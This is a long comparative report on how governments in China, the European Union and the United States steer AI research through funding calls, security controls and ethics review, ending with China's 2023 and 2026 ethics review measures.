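# State Influence and Research Ethics in AI: China, the European Union and the United States Compared

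## What counts as a restriction on AI research?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) means designing, training and testing computer systems that do things people do by thinking, such as recognising faces, translating texts and holding conversations. Universities, companies and state institutes carry it out. In China, the European Union (EU) and the United States, governments influence this research by funding it, requiring ethics review of some projects, and limiting, for security reasons, who may do which research and with whom.

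Western officials and commentators often claim that Chinese AI researchers face fewer formal ethics constraints than their American and European colleagues. Whether that is true depends a good deal on which constraints one counts. Export licensing rules, consent requirements and bans on autonomous weapons are all restrictions, but they protect different people, and a government can be strict about one and lax about another.

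### Money, ethics review and security controls

A government that funds research chooses which topics to support, and it often adds a mandate, a goal it expects researchers and companies to reach. China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national AI plan in July 2017. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) describes its aims as world leadership in AI by 2030 and an industry worth a trillion yuan, roughly 150 billion dollars. Such a plan forbids no research, but it still influences what gets studied, because scientists tend to choose questions that grants will fund and leave others alone.

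In an ethics review, a body that is normally an ethics committee inside a university, hospital or company examines a research project, usually before it starts, and can approve, change or refuse it on ethical grounds. The American form is the institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on human subjects. China extended ethics review to AI in April 2026, when ten government departments issued trial measures. According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), reviewers should focus on human well-being, fairness and controllability, and consider details such as how a team selects its training data.

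A security control is a limit that a government imposes on research, researchers or partners to protect national security or technology, rather than research subjects or the public at large. Export licensing is a familiar example. An American laboratory may need a licence to share certain advanced chip technology with a Chinese colleague, even one who works in the same building.

If the same laboratory also trains a face-analysis program on photographs from public websites, that work may well not need a full ethics review. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), a statement by the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research subjects, concludes that an existing exemption can cover much AI research. The laboratory would then be under a heavy control and light ethics oversight at the same time. The official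 who grants the licence considers where the technology is going rather than how the research affects the people in the photographs.

The Chinese government both promotes and restrains AI. It wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it also requires ethics review. Hengesbaugh reports in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a "comprehensive security barrier" for AI.

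Public debate tends to conflate ethics and security. In The Christian Science Monitor's *In race to dominate AI, US researchers debate collaboration with China*, Elsa Kania, a specialist on Chinese military technology, refers to "ethical and security concerns" about joint research. The newspaper found that American universities had sometimes unknowingly worked with Chinese scholars who were military officers. Checking for such partners is a security control, and even a perfect check would not show whether the joint project treats its subjects decently.

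The labels describe the grounds of a decision, and the lever can vary. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, set out a scheme at Stanford University in which researchers must think through the risks of a project to society before they can have their grant. The lever there is money, but the decision is an ethical one, so it counts as ethics review. (The board belongs to the university, so it is not state influence at all.)

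Product regulation and the AI profession's own ethics requirements also mostly do not restrict research, though they can appear to. *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, 2023) compares the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, with Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Both sets of rules mainly concern systems in use, such as software that screens job applicants or sets the pay and hours of delivery drivers. They may have little effect on a researcher whose program never leaves the laboratory. AI conferences now ask authors for ethics statements or checklists and let reviewers flag concerns, as *One Venue, Two Conferences* (2022) describes. The conferences do this without government backing, after the research is finished.

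### Why human-subject rules fit AI poorly

Most ethics review grew out of medicine. *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (Metcalf and Crawford, 2016) traces it to the Nuremberg Code, which followed Nazi medical atrocities and required every research subject's informed consent. In the United States, such principles became law only after scandals at home, most notoriously the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and in 1979 a national commission wrote the Belmont Report, which set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The report led to the Common Rule, the federal regulation that protects human subjects in research that federal agencies fund or conduct.

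Research ethics review is modeled on a doctor who does something to a patient. A committee can ask whether the patient knows the risks and may leave, and whether the likely benefit justifies the danger. Much AI research has no such patient, because a team downloads data that somebody else collected for another purpose and never meets the people in it. Metcalf and Crawford observe that computer scientists have long seen themselves as working on systems and mathematics, with human data as mere material for testing. American rules also rest on the assumption that data already public can do no more harm to the people it describes.

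A study that uses only public data can still harm people, because records that are fairly harmless alone can do harm when combined. This happened in 2016, when a group of researchers tried to identify the street artist Banksy. They mapped his works in London and Bristol, then compared the pattern with the former addresses of one man whom a newspaper had named, and with those of his wife. An ethical note at the end of the article said that the team respected the family's privacy and had therefore used only public data. The researchers also reported that an independent ethics board had reviewed the study. Metcalf and Crawford suspect that the board allowed it because the data was public, though they could not see the decision.

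A larger difficulty is that the people at greatest risk from AI research are often not in the data. PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022), a post by the head of an American association for research ethics, argues that the most serious danger is to the people on whom the system is later used. Downstream harm is harm to society from later use of a result, as distinct from harm to the people studied. The post gives the example of an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to pick out patients for extra care. Its designers had used past spending on health care as a measure of medical need. Black patients had less access to care and so had spent less, which led the algorithm to underestimate their needs. Getting consent from the people in the training data would not have protected the patients who missed out on extra care.

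Under the regulation, American review boards may count the knowledge expected from a study as a benefit, but should not count the long-range effects of applying that knowledge as risks, even when they foresee harm. SACHRP calls this treatment asymmetric and judges much AI research "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people involved. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein says a team can therefore start, finish and publish an AI project without any structured ethical reflection.

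More review would not necessarily mean better ethics. Social scientists have objected to the medical model for decades, and some of their objections are good. Metcalf and Crawford recall a field study of racial discrimination in housing in which the researchers wanted to interview landlords. Strictly requiring everyone's consent would have protected the landlords and could have prevented the study. SACHRP, though critical of the current approach, allows that it "is not necessarily wrong" and only predates the present use of data. Boards also lack capacity. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026), writing about health care, find that traditional IRBs struggle to keep pace with AI, which leads to delays and gaps in risk assessment. They propose matching the depth of review to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people. A country that sends every AI project to a committee might therefore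 create a lot of paperwork without protecting people much.

### Dual-use research and AI safety research

Downstream harm is hardest to judge in dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, or both civilian and military ones. Software that follows many moving objects through a video can help a car avoid pedestrians or help the police follow one person through a crowd. Some projects are better suited to one kind of use than the other. PRIM&R describes a 2017 study in which researchers claimed that an algorithm could recognise sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Critics worried that it would be useful to governments that punish homosexuality.

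AI safety research aims to find, measure and reduce the harm that AI systems may cause, including through misuse or loss of control. It is often dual-use, because testing whether a model will help a criminal requires trying to make it help, and criminals could use a method that works. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official Chinese text about AI *anquan* may concern accidents, attacks or political stability.

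Even safety research can proceed without any ethics committee seeing it. *ThinkSafe* (2026) presents a method for improving the safety of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The paper's standard conference checklist lists IRB approval as "N/A" because the work involved no human subjects. That answer is correct under the checklist's guidelines, but it doesn't show whether anyone outside the team considered what else the method could do.

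### Who is in charge

China's National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, which dates from 2020, guides ethics governance across all fields, and the Ministry of Science and Technology manages the committee's daily work, according to *The China AI and Autonomy Report* by Kerrigan, Herlevi and Pollpeter. For AI, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments implement and supervise the rules, while the science ministry remains responsible for overall coordination, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026).

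In the United States, the Office for Human Research Protections, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, oversees institutional review boards (IRBs). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles most export licences for technology with both civilian and military uses.

In the EU, the European Commission checks the ethics of projects that apply for EU research money, a process called the ethics appraisal. The Commission's AI Office helps enforce the AI Act. Ethics committees in universities and hospitals work largely under national law, and member states issue export licences.

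### The claim about China

The claim comes in several versions, and most of them are not about research ethics. As US defence secretary, Mark Esper warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised" as able to kill without human control, and contrasted this with American respect for law and ethics. "Unlike some parts of the world, American corporations have a choice," he said in Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics*. In 2023 an American general, Richard Moore, said the US military's approach to AI was more ethical than its adversaries' because America is a "Judeo-Christian society". Experts questioned this view when Stars and Stripes (2023) reported it. *The Wrong Lens* (Senz and Zhu, 2026) makes a more careful European case, that the EU's advantage over China may lie in ethics, transparency and regulation, but it is about biotechnology. None of these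 claims helps a researcher in China or the EU find out what approval an AI project needs.

The evidence for the contrary view can also show less than it seems to. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, calls it a Western misconception that China lacks debate about AI ethics, and notes that Chinese principles largely match those elsewhere. MERICS, a German institute for research on China, accepts that Chinese concern about AI ethics is genuine, but adds that it coexists with mass surveillance and ethnic profiling by the state. *One Venue, Two Conferences* finds similar ethics statements from Chinese and American researchers, but also disagreements over research practice. Stating principles is easy in any country. The claim can be tested only by breaking it into narrower questions.

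**What do the written rules require?** This is the easiest question to answer. China now has substantial written requirements. General measures on science ethics have been in force since December 2023, and measures specific to AI were added in 2026. But the wording of the rules matters as much as their number. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan found that some Chinese requirements for AI products were so vague that they effectively shifted power from companies to regulators, who could then demand any changes they wanted. A vague ethics rule could have the same effect, or it could go unused.

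Approval of a treatment does not guarantee that patients are protected, as a recent medical case from Shanghai shows. *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Qiu, 2026) describes a young girl whose parents paid a research team $860,000 for an experimental gene therapy. A leading hospital approved the treatment before toxicology results showed liver and kidney damage in monkeys, and the consent form did not mention the possibility of death. The girl died within days of the injection in March 2025. A year later the team published its preclinical findings in *Nature* without disclosing her death. One case from a field far from AI can't establish how Chinese committees usually behave, but it does show that approval is not proof that review worked. Ethics review of AI is even newer. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot in selected provinces to work out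 how to carry out the new reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

An ethics committee that is not independent of the state may follow its rules and still be unable to refuse a project the government wants. Its instructions may even include the government's interests. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the draft of China's AI measures as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. According to CSET's summary, committees were to confirm that a technology neither endangers human lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. American institutional review boards (IRBs) have a different weakness. Metcalf and Crawford describe the IRB system as self-regulation by research institutions, which gives a board some independence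 from the government but little from its own university.

The answers may differ. For example, China could have both the most demanding rules for AI research and the least independent reviewers. The common claim would then be false as people usually word it, but still partly true.

### A test project

An imaginary project will help compare the three systems. A university laboratory collects many public social media posts and trains a chatbot on them. It then tests whether the chatbot changes users' political opinions by asking them the same political questions before and after they talk with it.

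The project has a real precedent in the Facebook emotion study of 2014, one of the contentious cases that Metcalf and Crawford examine. Researchers altered the mix of posts that users saw and measured whether the mood of the users' own posts changed. The imaginary laboratory's project affects more groups of people. Those who wrote the posts used as training data have probably never heard of the project, and the users who talk to the chatbot may change their opinions. A party, a company or a government could also one day use the same method to try to persuade voters who took no part. The laboratory may intend its work as safety research, to find out how persuasive such systems are before somebody misuses them, but a propagandist could use the results as a manual. Only the country changes in this comparison, while the laboratory's staff, data and experiment stay the same.

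## How do governments steer what AI researchers study?

The laboratory with the persuasive chatbot needs a funder to pay for staff and computing time, unless its university covers those costs. A ministry can name a subject it wants studied, such as persuasion by chatbots, or, more specifically, a product it wants built, such as a program that catches nine out of ten manipulative messages. In principle, it could also demand a particular finding, such as that state broadcasters never manipulate anybody.

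China, the EU and the United States all name subjects for AI researchers to study, and some of their programmes specify products in considerable detail. Demands for a particular finding are much harder to spot, because officials rarely need to write them down when they can decline to fund research on unwelcome questions.

### From a national plan to a grant

Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes China's 2017 AI plan as a call for state bodies and private companies to support the central government. Researchers could not apply to the plan itself for funding, but ministries and cities turn such calls into programmes with budgets.

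In Shanghai, a city office chooses which AI projects to support under a theme set by the State Council. In 2025 the State Council published its "AI+" opinions, which urge most of the economy to adopt AI. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度上海市“人工智能+”及科学智能“百团百项”项目申报工作的通知* (2026) invites projects that put the opinions into practice. The city will support language models for banks, schools and hospitals, robots for factories, and young scientists who use AI on problems that matter to industry. Applicants must be organisations operating in Shanghai, own what they build, and state their targets and how far they have secured their funding.

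Governments sometimes adopt research themes that scientists proposed. Goodrich (2026), in *Inside China’s “AI for Science” Strategy*, credits the mathematician E Weinan with coining the phrase "AI for Science" in 2018. A dedicated institute opened in Beijing in 2021, and China's science ministry and national science foundation launched a formal initiative only in March 2023. Goodrich calls the approach largely scientist-led and then "bureaucratized".

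### The science foundation's 2026 AI call

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) funds basic research, mostly at universities and state institutes. NSFC's current guide for its programme on explainable and general-purpose AI methods, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), lists eleven topics.

Some of the topics would interest an AI laboratory anywhere. One is why models improve in regular ways as they grow. The team must test its explanation on a model with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Other topics are closer to industry. A team applying AI to aerospace engines must build at least three prototype engines of different thrust. Another must develop a simulator of the physical world that runs for at least 180 seconds and violates key physical constraints, such as conservation of energy, no more than 5 percent of the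 time.

Applicants need a senior academic title and experience in basic research, and the foundation excludes postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. Applicants must say at the start which topic their project fits and what it would contribute to the programme, but they write their own title, goals, methods and budget. In 2026 they could apply from 1 to 20 March, through a university or institute that had to check the application documents first. Winners must follow the programme's rules on sharing data and attend a yearly meeting with the other teams.

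The sums are small. NSFC planned to fund about five projects at roughly 2 million yuan each and about four at 3 to 5 million, all lasting three years, for a total of 22 to 30 million yuan (three to four million dollars). A year earlier, its *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) offered 48 to 60 million yuan for about 24 projects. In both years, NSFC named China's "dominant" position in international scientific competition as a purpose. The University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026), which summarises a comment by MERICS, reconciles this ambition with the modest grants by placing them within a long-term, systematic effort to bring AI into every branch of science.

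None of the eleven topics fits the chatbot laboratory, but it could still apply to NSFC for other grants, because the AI call is a small part of the foundation's spending. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) puts the foundation's 2026 budget for science grants at 41.86 billion yuan, more than a thousand times the AI call. Li (2026) reports that NSFC supported 58,800 projects in 2025. The average grant was about 630,000 yuan.

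Researchers propose their own subjects in NSFC's general programme. The foundation's application rules for 2026, *申请规定*, open its grants to scientists at registered institutions who have experience in basic research and either a doctorate or a senior title. Scientists with neither can apply if two senior colleagues in the field recommend them. The rules also contain research ethics requirements, which a scientist can first encounter through a grant.

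In *国家自然科学基金委员会信息科学部关于征集2026年度重大非共识项目立项建议的通告* (2026), NSFC's information science department asks for projects that are important, risky and so disputed that they would struggle in ordinary review. It offers 1 to 10 million yuan for each, so a single grant could be twice the largest in the AI call. The department means scientific disputes, and may be less willing to fund a project that is contentious because it measures political persuasion.

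### Programmes with targets

National Key R&D Programmes fund more applied research and give officials more say. The Ministry of Science and Technology and Ministry of Finance's *科技部 财政部关于印发《国家重点研发计划管理暂行办法》的通知* (2024) sets out the procedure. A government department, a locality, an institution or a company proposes a programme. The science ministry weighs the proposal against others and submits it for approval. A lead body, which may be another ministry, then writes a detailed plan and yearly calls for projects. A specialist agency receives the applications and organises expert review, but the lead body makes the final choice.

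An applicant must normally be an organisation registered in mainland China for at least a year, with a project leader no older than 60. The winner signs a statement of tasks, receives money as the work advances, and must meet milestones. The project receives a pass or fail within six months of its end. The lead body can then arrange for government agencies to buy a successful product.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering leads one of these programmes. In its management rules for the programme, *中国工程院办公厅关于印发《国家重点研发计划“工程科学与综合交叉”重点专项管理实施细则（暂行）》的通知* (2024), the academy undertakes to "choose topics for the country" and to carry out the decisions of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body above the science ministry.

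The most exact demands come from a separate program, the National Science and Technology Major Program on Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence. *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, the first 2026 call from the program's office, includes a task to build AI agents that form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. Within two years, the agents must complete at least 95 percent of their tasks, triple the efficiency of research, attract 30,000 scientific users and deliver at least five scientific breakthroughs. It is hard to see how anybody could promise five breakthroughs in advance, or who would judge whether they had been delivered.

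A team must provide at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan of central money, which favours applicants backed by a wealthy company or local government. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), a university's notice to its staff, lists the requirements for project leaders. They must have a doctorate or a senior title, have been born in 1966 or later, and spend at least six months a year on the project. Foreign scientists employed in mainland China may also lead projects.

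For one task, the office plans to fund three competing teams at once to build tools that detect and repair errors made by scientific AI systems. The tools must catch at least 90 percent of invented references, a demanding target that still leaves each team to judge which references are invented. Chinese technical calls like this one set performance requirements but leave the scientific conclusions open. They are more likely to harm research by discouraging curiosity, since a team that passes or fails on fixed numbers has little reason to investigate unexpected results.

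A call for proposals shows only what officials asked for, and research teams may have delivered something else. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of national AI strategies, likewise distinguishes an announced mandate from evidence of how it works in practice. English-language evidence of how mandates work in practice is patchy for China.

### Laboratories, investors and police forces

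State-backed laboratories get regular government money and have some say in how to use it. Luong puts government support for China's State Key Laboratories at $925 million in 2019 across all fields. Companies such as Huawei and iFlytek managed nearly 40 percent of the known laboratories in 2022, so the term "state laboratory" can be misleading.

Most researchers get this money by taking a job in such a laboratory, but some state-backed laboratories also help give out grants. In the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025), the commission and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory offer 500,000 yuan per project for the first year of work on topics such as robots that teach themselves new skills. Applicants must belong to an organisation in Shanghai.

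Government guidance funds buy shares in companies rather than paying for research directly. According to Luong, a government sets the fund's target size, contributes 20 to 30 percent of it and looks for other investors, often state-owned companies and banks. Managers with ties to the government then help choose the firms. To get this money, a researcher needs a company and must sell a stake in it. Luong also reports a good deal of waste, with many regions starting AI funds despite having few AI companies to invest in.

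*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studies how government venture funds choose AI companies. The SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford University brief on the study, reports that these funds invest in poorer regions that private investors avoid, and tend to back firms that have produced less software. These firms then grow faster than privately backed ones. Of the AI firms that received both government and private investment, 71 percent received the government investment first.

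Private investors may treat a government stake in a firm as a recommendation. Beraja, Peng and colleagues find that private funds follow government money especially when a firm's hometown government invests directly and the firm has a weak record, which is when a recommendation would tell investors the most. This pattern is stronger evidence than the order of investment alone, which could mean only that both investors liked the same firm. If this interpretation is right, a local official can steer more money than the government invests. It is unclear whether the resulting innovation justifies the expense.

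Government agencies also steer companies by buying from them. A company bids for a contract and builds what the agency has ordered. Luong cites 4Paradigm, which won an army contract in 2020 for software that supports decision-making and helps people and machines work together. The company also sells decision-making AI to civilian customers, in keeping with military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military research and industry.

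Some of the best evidence on how such contracts affect a company's research comes from face recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched Chinese face-recognition companies with the police contracts they had won. A police force with many cameras can give its supplier far more video to train software on than a force with few. The economists compared companies' software output before and after both kinds of contract, and found that companies supplying forces with many cameras went on to develop substantially more commercial software than those supplying forces with few. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), written with Andrew Kao, they found that local unrest led police to buy more face recognition, and that the suppliers then developed more software for both government and commercial customers.

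So police demand influences what these companies make, though apparently without crowding out their civilian work. The economists counted software products, which is a poor measure of their quality or originality. Police forces also don't pick suppliers at random, so even a careful comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Face recognition is an unusual case because the state owns so much of the video, and a company that trains a chatbot has less to gain from police footage.

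### How much China spends

Estimates of Chinese public spending on AI research have ranged from millions of dollars to tens of billions. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* quotes a speaker at a US Air Force event who put the spending at $12 billion and expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020.

*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), a study for CSET, estimates that the Chinese government spent "a few billion dollars" on AI research and development in 2018. Acharya and Arnold had only low to moderate confidence in that figure, but were more confident that the total was not tens of billions a year. No Chinese budget listed AI separately, so they estimated AI's share of two large programmes and applied it to all public research spending. For basic research, they searched the titles and abstracts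 of NSFC grants for AI terms. For applied research, they reviewed 594 projects in calls for the National Key R&D Programmes, of which 22 concerned AI by a strict standard and 85 by a generous one. The military part of the estimate is rougher still, because they had to assume both the size of the military research budget and AI's share of it.

Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit corporation, made a narrower estimate in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*. They counted only civilian spending that they could compare at least partly with American figures, and found $138 million for 2018, which they meant as a lower bound. They used the US government's definition of AI research, which puts projects mainly about robotics in another category. They chose not to extrapolate because the two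 programmes with good data accounted for only about a tenth of China's civilian public research spending.

The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their totals suggest, because most of the gap comes from what each included. The very large figures tend to come from a third source, announcements of investment funds. Tianjin, for example, announced a $15 billion fund for its AI industry, which commentators compared with annual federal research spending in the United States. Colvin and colleagues object that the Tianjin money did not appear to be annual, focused on research, or actually spent. The US federal government planned to spend nearly $1 billion on civilian AI research in 2020.

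All of these figures predate the boom in large language models, so they don't show what China spends in 2026. The newer documents add little. In its 2026 call, the office of the AI major project gives the ratio of outside money to central money, but not the amount of either.

### American agencies and political appointees

The United States, like China, sets detailed targets for some research. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, a programme manager picks a problem, writes a call for proposals with milestones and can stop paying teams that miss them. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives researchers more choice over what they study. It publishes both broad and specific calls, and outside scientists judge each proposal on its intellectual merit and wider benefits before the agency's staff decide whether to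 fund it.

The White House has recently begun to steer AI research more directly. Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, argues that the Trump administration's reputation for deregulating AI hides its "massive government projects". A prominent one in research is the Genesis Mission, which the president launched by executive order in November 2025. Goodrich describes it as an effort by several departments to get American scientists to use AI in fields such as biotechnology, fusion energy and semiconductors. The order put the Department of Energy in charge and told it to draw up a list of at least twenty scientific challenges, which researchers can then propose ways to meet.

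This looks much like China's programme for AI in science, and may share a side effect. Goodrich cites a January 2026 study that found natural scientists who relied heavily on AI tools shifted towards subjects with large existing datasets. A government that pays scientists to use AI may therefore unintentionally influence what they study.

Briefly's *AI and quantum science take centre stage under Trump* reports that AI topped the Trump administration's list of research priorities, and that the 2026 budget proposal included 3 percent more for AI at the NSF. But for 2027 the president asked Congress to cut the agency's total budget from $8.8 billion to $4 billion. The physics blog post *FY27 Presidential budget request* (2026) points out that Congress largely ignored similar recommendations the year before, though the request still sets the agencies' priorities.

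The administration has also withdrawn money it had already awarded. In the spring of 2025 the NSF terminated more than a thousand grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation. The agency said in a statement of priorities that April that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe on free speech. An American version of the chatbot laboratory would have to word its grant application carefully, because an official could easily read a study of how chatbots change political opinions as a study of misinformation, even if it isn't. Some researchers sued over lost grants, and in June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered several agencies to restore grants to University of California scientists.

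In August 2025 the US president signed an order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, that directs agencies to have senior political appointees check whether new funding calls and discretionary grants fit the agency's priorities and the national interest. Scientific reviewers still give their opinion, but only as advice. The order also directs agencies to write grant terms that let them end an award when it no longer serves their priorities.

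A political appointee with these powers can stop an experiment from taking place, and a scientist who fears losing a grant halfway through may avoid the subject altogether. The risk extends beyond single grants. AIP's *The Week of March 16, 2026* (2026) reports that officials were deciding how to divide up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a leading climate laboratory. The NSF had announced the restructuring shortly after the White House budget director posted about the centre on social media. Such decisions have so far favoured AI, at least where the research promises discoveries or military strength.

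### Horizon Europe

The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027 with a budget of roughly 95 billion euros across all fields. To set the programme's priorities, the European Commission first agrees a multi-year strategy with the member states, then drafts work programmes that describe each topic, the expected outcomes and the available funding. A committee of national representatives votes on the drafts before the Commission adopts them. This process takes so long that a topic in a fast-moving area of AI can be out of date by the time the call for proposals opens.

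For most topics, at least three organisations from different countries have to apply together, one of them in an EU member state. They must explain how their project would contribute to the expected outcomes. Independent experts score each proposal on excellence, likely impact and the quality of the work plan, and the Commission funds the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. Successful proposals may also have to pass the ethics appraisal.

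The European Research Council, which is part of Horizon Europe, sets no topics. A single scientist can propose any question, and panels of scientists judge the proposal on excellence alone. The chatbot laboratory could apply there, or look for partners and wait for a topic on democracy and technology, which the work programmes have regularly included. The Commission would expect such a project to be useful to democratic institutions, but it doesn't prescribe whether the study should find the chatbot persuasive. The laboratory could also apply to national agencies, since member states still provide most public research money in Europe.

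### Companies that don't need a grant

All these channels matter most to universities, public institutes and young companies. Much of China's most advanced AI comes from firms that can pay for their own research. The investment fund High-Flyer financed DeepSeek, whose founder also ran the fund. In preliminary tests that Goodrich cites, DeepSeek's R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 on data analysis tasks taken from scientific papers, at about a thirteenth of the cost. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on computing and AI infrastructure over three years. Its average yearly spending under that plan would be about three times NSFC's yearly budget for all the sciences, though the money is more for data centres and equipment than for research.

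ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) finds that state-directed capital has helped AI companies most in regions that private investors overlook. Arenal, Armuña and colleagues interviewed experts on Chinese AI for *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (2025), and they place national, regional and local government at the centre of the system. But they attribute the country's progress largely to quick adoption and to competition between regional clusters for talent and capital, which a ministry can encourage but not easily direct. Luong adds that officials influence private investors by signalling which industries they favour.

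In the United States, too, private companies develop the leading models. A government that wants to change such a company's research has to buy from it, invest in it, persuade it or regulate it. Chinese officials have also put companies in charge of some National Key R&D Programmes, but they seem unsure how to manage this arrangement. In *国家自然科学基金委员会高技术研究发展中心关于征集2026年度第一批战略研究课题承担单位的公告* (2026), NSFC's High Technology Research and Development Center invites bids to study the problem, including how to align a company's goals with national strategy and get it to invest more in basic research.

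## What ethics review must AI research in China pass?

A Chinese AI researcher may need an ethics committee's approval before starting work, even after winning a grant. Two sets of trial rules govern that approval. The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (the 2023 Measures) have applied to all fields of science since 1 December 2023. In 2026, ten government departments issued more specific measures for AI (the 2026 AI Measures), but these leave many matters to the 2023 Measures, so researchers need to read both.

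### From gene editing to AI

The system owes much to a medical scandal. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to protect them from their father's HIV. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) write in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that the institutional ethics committee had not complied with the regulations, while provincial investigators concluded that He Jiankui had forged the ethics approval. No criminal law yet dealt with gene-edited babies, so in December 2019 a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. Legislators have since banned implanting edited human embryos.

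China's leaders approved a plan for a national ethics committee in 2019. In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy document, which CSET translated as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. The document made universities, laboratories and other institutions mainly responsible for reviewing their own research, with the science ministry in overall charge. It named AI among the fields that deserve particular scrutiny. It also encouraged universities to teach ethics to undergraduates and postgraduates, according to the South China Morning Post's *China strengthens ethics oversight on science and technology research projects involving humans*.

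The 2023 Measures turned this policy into a procedure. According to the science ministry's notice, the Central Science and Technology Commission, the Party body above the ministry, had agreed to them. The ten issuing bodies included the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission. The internet regulator, the central bank and the national planning commission signed the 2026 AI Measures, but no military body did.

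The industry ministry released a draft of the 2026 AI Measures for comment in August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. Published accounts date the final measures differently. The final notice, which GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* reproduces, is dated 20 March 2026. The ministry published it on 2 April, and Xinhua reported it a day later. The measures apply from the date of issue, which the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, take to be 2 April.

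### Who needs an ethics committee

Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that work on AI are responsible for reviewing their own projects. Article 9 of the 2026 AI Measures requires them to set up an ethics committee in line with Article 4 of the 2023 Measures. But Article 4 requires a committee only if an organisation's research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics, and it doesn't define "sensitive".

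Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial English translation, interprets the new rule as covering every university, institute and company that develops AI. On that reading, a start-up that makes invoice-reading software would need a committee. The narrower reading fits better with Article 12, which gives organisations without a committee another way to obtain ethics review.

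Article 7 of the 2023 Measures, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), requires a committee to have at least seven members. The members must include specialists in the science concerned, in ethics and in law, both men and women, and people from outside the organisation. For AI, Article 10 of the newer measures also requires experts in the technology and its applications. The employer must provide staff, an office and money, and let the committee work independently.

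At least five members of the ethics committee must attend a meeting. (SESEC mistakenly gives this quorum as the usual minimum size of a committee.) Any decision needs the votes of two-thirds of those present. If five attend, four must agree, so two members can hold up a project.

An organisation that has no committee, or whose committee cannot handle the review, can take its project to a service centre. A researcher without an employer must use a service centre. Provincial governments and ministries set up these centres inside existing organisations and supervise them. For listed high-risk research, government departments organise a second review, called an expert re-examination. A centre can conduct first reviews and expert re-examinations, but Article 11 bars it from doing both for the same project.

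### The ordinary review

Under Article 12, the project leader first submits a research plan, an assessment of ethical risks with plans for controlling them, and a signed promise to respect ethics and research integrity. The research plan must name the sources of funding and data, explain how the algorithm works and how the team will test it, and describe the expected products and users. The risk assessment must cover the technology's expected applications as well as the experiment, whereas American review boards should not count harm from those applications as a risk.

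Article 15 lists six matters for the committee to examine. On human well-being, the committee considers whether the project has scientific and social value and whether the benefits justify the risks. On fairness, it looks at how the team selects training data and whether the design prevents discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", a phrase Geopolitechs connects with how ride-hailing and food delivery platforms treat drivers and couriers. It also checks whether the system is controllable, including whether users can intervene in its operation and whether it can cope with extreme situations.

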